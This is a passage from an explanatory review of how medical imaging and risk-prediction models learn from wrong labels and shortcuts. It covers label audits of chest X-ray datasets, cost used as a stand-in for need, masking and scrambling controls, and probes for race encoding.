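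This could give statistical audits more information. If one team notes which X-rays show a chest drain, another can calculate the utility and detectability of drains without examining the images again. However, the living review relies on volunteer contributions and, as proposed, has no procedure for checking their accuracy.

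## Checks of the labels against the patients' actual condition

Statistical audits and internal tests assume that the labels are correct. If the labels are wrong in a way that a model can learn, the model can match every label and still be wrong about the patients.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test X-rays are labeled "pneumonia", but only 40 of those 100 patients have pneumonia, and none of the other 900 do. A model that reproduces every label has false negative and false positive rates of zero on this test, although 60 of the 100 patients it flags do not have the disease. A model that is right about all 1,000 patients appears to miss 60% of the cases, so a developer who compared the two on this internal test would choose the model that copies the errors.

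A model can learn to repeat labelling errors only if they follow a pattern in the images. Random errors mostly make a model look worse than it is. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) reports a patterned error in ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the images labelled "emphysema", a lung disease, 86% showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. The labelling software had apparently not distinguished the two uses of the word. A model could score well on this label by detecting air under the skin, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

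### Where labels come from

The labels in most large chest X-ray collections come from software that searches radiologists' reports for the names of findings. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) reproduces the report of a lymphoma patient who had an X-ray to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found no sign of pneumonia, but the software labelled the image as pneumonia.

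Radiologists often omit findings that the referring doctor already knows about or does not need, and some reports state only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray. Better software for reading the reports would not recover what was left out. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) includes 650 cases labeled from both images and reports. The two people who read the images labeled every case for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The two who read the reports did so for only 195 and 219 cases, presumably because the other reports did not mention effusion.

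Billing codes and other recorded diagnoses depend on a clinician having made the diagnosis, so a patient with an undiagnosed disease has no code for it and enters the dataset as healthy. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that such labels can also reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources instead of standard diagnostic criteria.

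A single expert's opinion avoids the text-mining errors but depends on how that expert understands the question. Stanford radiologists labelled each study in MURA, a collection of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays, "normal" or "abnormal" during their routine work, without a shared definition. Oakden-Rayner re-read 714 of the studies and found that 92% of those showing fractures had been labelled abnormal, but only 60% of those showing degenerative joint disease. The Stanford team suggested privately that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

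A biopsy gives more direct evidence of disease because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. But a needle can miss a tumour, and pathologists can disagree about borderline samples. Clinicians also take biopsies mainly from lesions that worry them, so a dataset of biopsied lesions contains few obviously harmless ones and leaves out cancers that nobody suspected.

### Early re-readings of the NIH chest X-rays

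The NIH released ChestX-ray14 in 2017, with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and its documentation listed an expected label accuracy above 90%. For his 2019 study, Oakden-Rayner checked whether the labelled finding was visible in 50 images per label. He applied a permissive rule, accepting any image that could plausibly show the finding, and a stricter one closer to clinical practice. The table gives the share of labelled images he accepted, next to the NIH team's estimate, which came from comparing labels with reports in another dataset.

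| Label | NIH team's estimate | Re-reading, permissive | Re-reading, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | none | 14% | 10% |

The pneumothorax label was right only 60% of the time in images without a chest drain, although it looks like the most reliable of these labels. Of the images with this label, 80% showed a drain, the familiar shortcut for models, and often the collapsed lung was no longer visible in them.

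These figures come from one reader, who worked from images of reduced quality. Converting the images to a smaller file format had removed so many shades of grey that the heart often appeared solid white, hiding anything behind it. The figures also do not include findings the labels had missed, because the reader checked each image only for the label it already had.

Another team had earlier visually labeled some of the images. Measured against these labels, the original software-generated labels had an F1 of 0.288. Individual radiologists scored higher, between 0.35 and 0.44, but their agreement with the team's labels was still poor.

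### The 2025 audit of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

Rafferty and colleagues examined two larger collections, MIMIC-CXR (377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital) and CheXpert (224,316 from Stanford). The same software had labelled both. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images per dataset, 20 for each of six labels. They recorded whether they agreed with the label and, if not, which label they would have chosen instead. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed.

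| Label | MIMIC-CXR, reader 1 | MIMIC-CXR, reader 2 | CheXpert, reader 1 | CheXpert, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 52% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

The bottom row is not the share of correct labels in either dataset, because "no finding" is much more common in practice than in this sample. Weighting the six labels by their frequency in the team's training data raises agreement to about 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR and 55% and 57% for CheXpert. The figures for single labels are rough because each is based on 20 images, so an observed 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to over 60%.

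The result for lung cancer is partly due to the researchers' choice of label. The datasets have no lung cancer label, so the researchers used "lung lesion" instead, on a radiologist's advice. A reader could therefore reject "cancer" for an image that does show a harmless lesion. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the readers changed 18 of the "cancer" labels to "no finding".

The researchers then compared the disputed labels with the original reports. In CheXpert, the report agreed with the radiologist rather than the label in 64 of 70 cases. For MIMIC-CXR, they count 61 such cases out of 71, though their categories add up to 74. Most of these errors therefore seem to have occurred when the software converted reports into labels. Oakden-Rayner had put more of the blame on incomplete reports, but he could not check the reports behind ChestX-ray14 because they are not public. Better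 software can correct extraction errors across a whole dataset with little manual work, but someone has to look at the images again to find what the reports left out.

Rafferty and colleagues did not re-score any model against the radiologists' readings, so the audit does not show how much measured accuracy would change with better labels. The large falls in accuracy they report come from testing models on other datasets. One network trained on MIMIC-CXR had an average AUC of 0.879 on held-back images from the same dataset and 0.501, no better than guessing, on CheXpert. Rafferty and colleagues suggest that poor labels partly explain such falls. But the same software labelled both datasets, so a difference in labelling tools can't explain this one, and the patients and equipment also differed.

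### Cost as a stand-in for need

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems were using to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. Health systems treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

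The researchers obtained the risk scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The main test was calibration by race. If *R* is the risk score and *Y* is an outcome, the score is unbiased for that outcome when

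E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black].

Black and White patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. This was nearly true for cost but not for health. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. These measurements matter because the number of diagnoses, like cost, depends partly on access to doctors.

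The two results are consistent because less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower per year. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore had to underestimate their need, and comparing its predictions with actual costs could not have revealed this underestimate.

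Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by simulating a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models that differed only in the label, and tested them on a third of the data, which they had held back from training. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

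| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ only modestly in how well they find costly or sick patients, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

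Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost as the label with a combination of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. These counts measure how well the scores match illness, not whether patients' health improved.

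Gulamali and colleagues reanalyzed this example with AEquity, which compares how hard each group's data are to learn. Among high-risk patients, the racial difference in AEquity's measure was 0.47 when the label was total cost (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52), which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4 between the two groups' estimated sample sizes. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was indistinguishable from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). Among lower-risk patients, differences remained under every label but were smallest for chronic conditions. The reanalysis needed only 1,024 patients, but AEquity measures whether the groups' data look alike, which is less direct evidence of bias than finding that one group is sicker at the same score.

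When a developer has no better label than cost, removing inputs can help, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released, they trained two models to predict future cost. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

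They explain that an input can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the patient's actual condition. Let *Y* be need, *Y′* cost, *X* current health and *Z* an extra input such as past spending. If, among patients with the same *X*, *Z* is on average positively correlated with *Y′* but negatively correlated or uncorrelated with *Y*, leaving *Z* out reduces the squared error for need. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in *Z*. Leaving *Z* out also makes the prediction of cost worse, so a developer who tested only against cost would keep it. The correlation with *Y* is usually unknown because the dataset doesn't record need. Someone has to measure the correlation in at least a sample of patients or make an assumption about it.

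### What a second reading can settle

Re-reading images works well for finding labels that contradict the image, such as "emphysema" for air under the skin. It works less well when the finding is subtle. The two radiologists in the 2025 audit disagreed on whether to accept the label for 20% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 19% of the CheXpert images. In most of these cases, one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the finding. In his MURA review, Oakden-Rayner also found several subtle fractures and two bone lesions among images that he had first read as normal.

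More readers can reduce such errors. For *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019), two experienced radiologists re-read 565 X-rays, and the researchers counted the original label as a third vote. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model extracts labels from reports and three radiologists independently check them against the images. Seeing the proposed labels first may make the radiologists more inclined to agree with them.

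If three readers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. But mistakes are often not independent. If a tumour is hidden behind the heart, all three readers will probably miss it, and the majority label will be wrong. If a model detected the tumour, that would then be counted as a false positive.

Readers who see only the image also lack information that the original doctor had. A doctor may diagnose pneumonia from a faint shadow because the patient has a fever. Oakden-Rayner argues that a label based on the image alone may still be better for training, since a model can learn only what is in the image. That argument is weaker for testing, because a hospital needs to know how many patients with pneumonia the model will miss, including those whose X-rays look normal.

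The best reference depends on what the model is supposed to detect. The majority opinion of several readers is a reasonable standard for something defined by its appearance, such as an enlarged heart shadow. For cancer, biopsy is better evidence when a lesion has been sampled, and follow-up can cover patients who had no biopsy. If no cancer appears over the next year or two, the original image was probably free of it. Follow-up can be wrong, because some patients move away and some tumours begin after the image or grow too slowly to appear in time. It also takes years, so large public datasets often rely on the radiologist's report.

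## Experiments that remove the medical information

Even when every label is correct, a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers can use a negative control to check whether a dataset allows this. For example, a laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain no virus, and a positive result there means that something is wrong with the test. In medical AI, researchers remove the evidence of disease from every case, then train and test a model on what is left. If nothing else in the data predicts the label, the AUC should be about 0.5.

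At the two skin clinics, this would mean cutting the lesion out of every photograph. A network could still use the remaining skin and background to tell the cameras apart, so it would get an AUC of about 0.70, like the camera-only model. The experiment works even if nobody recorded which camera took each picture, whereas a statistical audit would need that record. But someone has to decide which part of the data contains the disease.

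The results also depend on whether researchers retrain the model after removing the evidence. *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc* (Hemelings, Elen and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of the back of the eye. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. One sign is a high cup-to-disc ratio, meaning that the hollow in the centre of the disc has grown. A network trained on whole photographs explained 77% of the variation in this ratio. When the researchers covered the disc and a wide area around it with a black circle, the same network explained only 17%, but a network trained on photographs with the circle explained 37%. Some of the first network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar circle rather than the missing disc. Retraining better measures the information left in the picture,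 but the retrained network is a new model, so its score doesn't show what the original one relies on.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, and 1,345 eye photographs from Chákṣu, a glaucoma dataset. They made five versions of each dataset and trained the same type of network on each version. One version contained the whole images. Two had the lungs or optic disc removed, either along the exact outline or as a rectangle around it. The other two kept only the area inside the outline or rectangle.

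Covering both lungs with one rectangle removes more medical information than cutting out their exact shape. The rectangle also hides the heart, which doctors examine to diagnose cardiomegaly, and the outline of the lungs.

Networks trained on X-rays without this rectangle still predicted all five findings. The lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. For pleural effusion, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 for every version of the dataset when the training and test images had the same masking. For comparison, Sourget and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUC was 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so the image borders seem to contain more information about the labels than these three facts.

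The researchers also tested the network trained on whole X-rays. For every finding, it did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. With exact outlines, its AUC on lungs alone was near or below 0.5 for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia. These results are weaker evidence than those from the retrained networks, because an image with only the lungs is mostly blank and looks less like a normal X-ray than an image without lungs does. The network's internal representations of whole X-rays were also more similar to those of images without lungs (0.90, where 1 means they point in the same direction) than to those of images with only the lungs (0.76).

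To check whether a person could make the diagnosis from the same images, Sourget and colleagues gave 75 of them to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In the images without lungs, the resident identified 2 of 35 findings, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The resident was the only reader, was not told the direction of the X-ray beam, and found even some whole images hard to interpret. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the networks were using signs that doctors would easily recognise.

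The researchers used an explanation method that covers parts of an image and records how the score changes. It identified pacemakers as one cue for cardiomegaly. In images without lungs, it often highlighted areas at the edge, and the researchers could see no reason for this.

If the cues are specific to PadChest, they should help little on other datasets. Networks trained on images with the lung rectangle removed had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58 on whole X-rays from the NIH collection, but networks trained on exact cut-outs of the lungs did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. The low scores could also come from training on masked images and testing on whole ones, or from the many wrong labels in the NIH collection.

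### Why the glaucoma results looked clean

The eye photographs gave the pattern one would hope for.

| Part of the photograph used in training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Only the disc, rectangle | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except the disc, rectangle | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks did only slightly better than guessing, or did worse. However, Sourget and colleagues suspected that the networks might be using the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own. They enlarged the cut-out in photographs of eyes with glaucoma and left the photographs of healthy eyes unchanged. For the network trained on exact cut-outs of the disc, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed at 1.0 for larger ones.

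Disc size is a shortcut inside the region that doctors examine. Removing the disc also removes the cue, so the AUC falls to chance and the control does not detect the shortcut. In the chest X-rays, at least some of the cues were outside the lungs, so masking the lungs left them in place. Disc size misleads doctors too. They are more likely to mistake a large healthy disc for glaucoma and to miss the disease in a small one. Because disc size varies between populations, a model that relies on it could do worse in groups that are scarce in its training data.

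The black background around a cut-out makes its size unusually easy to measure, so the size test does not prove that the network trained on whole photographs uses disc size. The black background may also be why the exact cut-outs gave a higher AUC than the whole photographs.

### Scrambled pixels, heartbeats and words

Masking requires an outline of the relevant organ in every image, and it has no obvious equivalent for a heart recording or a doctor's note. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, used a more general method. They randomly shuffled the pixels of an X-ray or CT scan, the points in time of an electrocardiogram (ECG), or the words of a hospital discharge summary and the letters within each word. They also converted lung sounds into images and scrambled those. The order changed each time a case came up in training,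 so a network could not learn to undo it.

Scrambling an X-ray's pixels destroys the anatomy but leaves the number of dark, grey and white pixels unchanged. If a scanner produces slightly brighter images, they remain brighter after scrambling, and if one ward has both its own scanner and sicker patients, brightness predicts the label. Ong Ly and colleagues assume that medical evidence lies mostly in the arrangement of the data, and therefore that an AUC above 0.5 on scrambled data mostly reflects how the hospital collected the data.

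The experiment covered 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. On average, networks trained on scrambled data had an AUC of 0.73 on scrambled test cases from the same source. For ECGs, the AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for intact recordings. Networks trained on scrambled data also tended to have higher AUCs on datasets where ordinary models did well (rank correlation 0.80).

### Estimating the AUC at another hospital

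Ong Ly and colleagues use the scrambled score to predict how well a model will do elsewhere, without any data from elsewhere. They take the part of the scrambled AUC that is above chance and subtract it from the ordinary internal AUC:

estimated external AUC = internal AUC − (scrambled AUC − 0.5) = internal AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5.

For the MIMIC chest X-rays, this gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72. The model's measured AUC on CheXpert, which comes from another hospital, was 0.73. The table lists all 11 comparisons and uses the published estimates, some of which differ by 0.01 from those calculated from the rounded figures.

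| Training data | Outside test data | Internal | Scrambled | Estimate | Measured outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC X-rays | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC X-rays | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert X-rays | MIMIC | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert X-rays | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC and CheXpert | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
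| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic lung CT | Radiotherapy planning CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs, Germany | Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, Boston | Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The estimate was closer than the internal AUC in 8 of the 11 comparisons. Ong Ly and colleagues report an average error of 0.04, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. The average absolute error is about 0.05 for the estimate and about 0.17 for the internal AUC.

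That is a large improvement, although the measured values all lie between 0.58 and 0.77, so guessing 0.68 every time would have been off by only about 0.06. Nobody could have known in advance to guess 0.68, but there are too few comparisons to show that the formula distinguishes models that generalize well from those that don't. Some of the matches are also weak evidence. For example, the 95% interval for the lung sounds in Jordan runs from 0.38 to 0.81, so almost any estimate would have fallen within it.

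The table also shows a risk of pooling data. Adding the NIH X-rays to MIMIC raised the scrambled AUC from 0.63 to 0.68, while the AUC on CheXpert fell from 0.73 to 0.69. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognise each image's collection and apply that collection's shortcuts, as a model could with the two skin clinics.

### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that nothing a network learns from scrambled data helps it on data from other sources. Ong Ly and colleagues tested this by taking the networks they had trained on scrambled data and running them on scrambled data from the outside sources. The average AUC was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the assumption mostly held. The exception was ECGs, where the AUC was 0.60.

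ECGs also gave the worst estimate, 0.52 against a measured 0.70 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79). This is probably because one of the two diagnoses was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces taller spikes. Scrambling destroys the shape of the heartbeat but keeps every voltage, including the high ones. Those high voltages would be a real sign of disease, but the formula subtracts them as if they were a shortcut. The equipment may also have contributed, since both ECG collections came from the same manufacturer's machines and a cue from the machines could have carried over.

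With a scrambled AUC of 0.88, the formula's estimate cannot exceed 0.62, even for a model with an internal AUC of 1. The estimate would therefore have been below the measured 0.70 for any model trained on these ECGs.

The other assumption is that a model trained on intact data relies on everything that a scrambled model could learn, but it may not need to. Suppose the shape of the heartbeat alone gives an AUC of 0.85 at every hospital, while brightness or voltage alone gives 0.85 at only one. A model that uses only the shape will also get 0.85 at the other hospitals, but the formula predicts 0.50.

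Something like this may have happened with the model trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC. Its estimated AUC was 0.72 and its measured AUC was 0.77, which was closer to the uncorrected internal AUC of 0.79. The model trained on scrambled CheXpert images had an AUC of only 0.45 on scrambled MIMIC images, so whatever it had learned about brightness was useless at the other hospital. Yet the ordinary model's AUC fell by only 0.02 there. Either the ordinary model had not relied much on brightness, or the MIMIC cases were easier and made up for the loss. The formula does not account for how difficult the new cases are.

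The estimate can also be too high, because scrambling removes some shortcuts along with the anatomy. In the pictures of stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used, the network relied on the objects' positions, which scrambling erases completely. Ong Ly and colleagues warn that their figure is not a strict lower bound, and suggest using another method, such as masking the lungs, if a cue is likely to be structural.

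### Predicting beer and beans from a knee

Researchers can leave the images intact and train a model to predict an impossible target, something the images should not be able to show. A model that predicts it anyway must be using an indirect route. The best-known example is a study by Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling, in which knee X-rays seemed to reveal a patient's diet. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) describes how they trained one small network for each food, using more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients taken at five sites. The AUC was 0.63 for avoiding refried beans and 0.73 for avoiding beer.

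*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on this result, warns that networks can find chance associations even in datasets of random numbers. But chance patterns normally fail on new cases, and Hill's team ruled out chance as the explanation for the patterns they found.

The team suspected that the shortcuts came from differences in X-ray equipment and the markers each clinic puts on its images. ZME Science also lists the placement of labels and the blacked-out areas that hide patients' details. The networks could identify the clinic with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. They could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that the models picked up other patterns when the researchers removed differences between sites or manufacturers. Dartmouth Health describes the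 attempts to eliminate the bias as only marginally successful.

Some of these shortcuts depend on the patient rather than the equipment. Men's and women's knees differ, and men drink more beer on average, so a network could predict beer drinking partly from anatomy. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) found a similar shortcut for health insurance, which a network predicted with an AUC of 0.70. The network seemed to focus on joints and the edges of bones, which suggests that it was estimating age. The AUC for marital status was 0.58.

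When a network predicts something that an X-ray shouldn't reveal, it shows that the images contain other cues and that a network can learn them. It doesn't show that a model trained to diagnose arthritis uses the same cues, and Hill's team says so. The result is most useful as a standard of comparison. If a researcher reports that knee X-rays predict an unexpected condition with an AUC of 0.70, there is good reason to ask for more evidence, because a network can predict whether patients drink beer from the same kind of images with an AUC of 0.73.

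### When the leftovers contain real signs of disease

The main objection to masking and scrambling is that they may not remove all the medical information. Fluid around a lung looks white on an X-ray, so a scrambled image of a patient with a large effusion may still have more white pixels. A mask that follows the exact outline of the lungs can leave a shape that the disease has altered. Ong Ly and colleagues give the example of obesity, which is a risk factor for an enlarged heart and may show up in the brightness of an X-ray. They leave open whether a model that uses this information is taking a shortcut.

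Medical information and shortcuts can be hard to separate in brain scans. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of removing the skull from MRI scans with software, a common step before training. They used 990 scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. Removing the skull raised accuracy from 71% to 82%. They then turned the stripped scans into pure black and white, which removed the differences in shade between types of brain tissue. Accuracy was still 78% to 82%, depending on the threshold.

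Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the outline that skull removal creates, and call this a shortcut. But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and the researchers chose the black-and-white thresholds so that shrinkage would remain visible, so the networks may have been measuring a real effect of the disease. The experiment shows that the networks needed little information about tissue shades, but it doesn't show whether the shape they used came from the disease or from the skull-removal software.

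Hemelings and colleagues interpret a high score after masking as a medical discovery. In 13,551 photographs from a Belgian eye clinic, their network detected glaucoma with an AUC of 0.94. Networks retrained with the optic disc and a wide area around it covered still reached about 0.88. On 1,200 photographs from an outside collection, the AUC was 0.87 with whole images and 0.80 with the largest circle masked. The researchers think the network detected thinning of the nerve fibres that spread out from the disc, a known effect of glaucoma. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted the areas where the layer of these fibres is thickest.

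Their masks avoid one problem in the Chákṣu experiment because each circle had a fixed size relative to the image and so gave no information about the size of the disc. The result on outside photographs also makes it less likely that the model relied on a cue specific to the Belgian clinic.

Age is harder to rule out. In the Belgian data, 3% of the photographs of people aged 20 to 39 showed glaucoma, compared with 82% for people aged 80 and over. Based on the published shares for each age group, ranking the photographs by age group alone would give an AUC of about 0.78. If the model can infer a patient's age from the retina around the disc, much of the 0.88 could come from age. The link between age and glaucoma would also hold at other clinics. Reporting the AUC among patients of similar age would help separate the two explanations.

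Researchers can reduce the problem of leftover signs of disease by choosing more carefully what to remove. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that filling a removed area of a chest X-ray with realistic content avoided a distortion that a uniform patch introduced. In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) trains a network only on a blank piece of background, 20 by 20 pixels. This area is much less likely to contain signs of disease, so a high score is stronger evidence of a problem with the images. Where there is no blank background, Erukude shuffles whole tiles of the image instead of single pixels. Larger tiles destroy less of the anatomy and may leave a recognisable piece of it.

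### When a control finds nothing

A network can score an AUC of 0.5 after masking or scrambling even when the original data contain a shortcut. The masked region may have contained the cue, such as the size of the optic disc, or scrambling may have destroyed it. The network may also have been too small, or trained too briefly, to find a cue that remained. Ong Ly and colleagues point out that a developer could tune a model badly and then claim that the data contain no bias. A fair test would give the network at least as much training and tuning on the altered data as on the originals.

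*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) studies models that outline structures in medical images with the help of a written caption. It states that a score from part of the input is only a lower bound on the information available in that part, and that a high score does not show that a model given the full input uses that information. The study therefore combines a test on captions alone with retraining.

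Another 2026 study, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, masks parts of an X-ray or swaps it for another patient's while keeping the question the same. Swapping is better than masking in one respect, because the model receives a normal X-ray with no black areas or artificial outlines. If the new patient has a different diagnosis but the model gives the same answer, it has not responded to the evidence in the image.

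## Experiments that test whether a trained model uses a suspected cue

Removing the lungs from images or scrambling the pixels can show what else in a dataset predicts the label, but not whether a particular diagnostic model uses it. Researchers can look inside the model for signs of a suspected cue, such as the patient's age. They can also change the cue and measure how the model's output changes.

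### Probes and the recognition of race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and the networks also worked on X-rays from other hospitals. Differences in age, sex, diagnoses and body build explained little of this performance. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of all four factors reached 0.65. The networks did better than chance even when the researchers shrank the X-rays to 4 by 4 pixels.

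It is still unclear what the networks detect. They did well even when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so local differences in how staff take X-rays are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on heart ultrasound predicted race less accurately than age or sex, and did not generalize well to other hospitals. It suggests that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes the differences between sets of X-rays in words, also attributes race recognition largely to non-biological factors. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

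Researchers can use a probe to look for information about race in a network trained to detect disease. A neural network turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and its last layer combines these numbers into a disease score. To build a probe, researchers freeze the network, remove the last layer and train a new one to predict race from the same numbers. This is similar to measuring detectability in G-AUDIT, but the probe uses the model's representation instead of the image. An early version of the race study applied such a probe to disease models. It could predict race, and the researchers concluded that disease models were likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

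Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) challenged this conclusion in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They trained probes on four networks using X-rays from CheXpert. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
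| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained only on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network in the third row was never trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to extract race from them. Yet the probe predicted race as well from its features as from those of the disease models. Even a network with random weights preserved enough information from the image for a probe to use. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute. They compare probing to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

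The reason is visible in the arithmetic of the last layer. If **h** is the representation, the disease score is

*s* = **w** · **h** + *b*,

where the weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training on disease. The probe has its own weights **v**. Suppose that **h** contains two numbers, one that rises with fluid around the lungs and one that rises with age. The disease layer can give the second number a weight of zero, while the probe uses only that number and predicts age perfectly. More generally, if **w** and **v** are at right angles, a change in **h** along **v** alters the probe's answer but leaves the disease score as it was.

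Glocker and colleagues checked whether the representation separated patients by race or sex in the same direction as by disease. Their plots showed no obvious alignment, but statistical tests found some links, including a shift in the score for pleural effusion among Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they warn that plots can miss weak relationships.

### Heat maps and OSCAR

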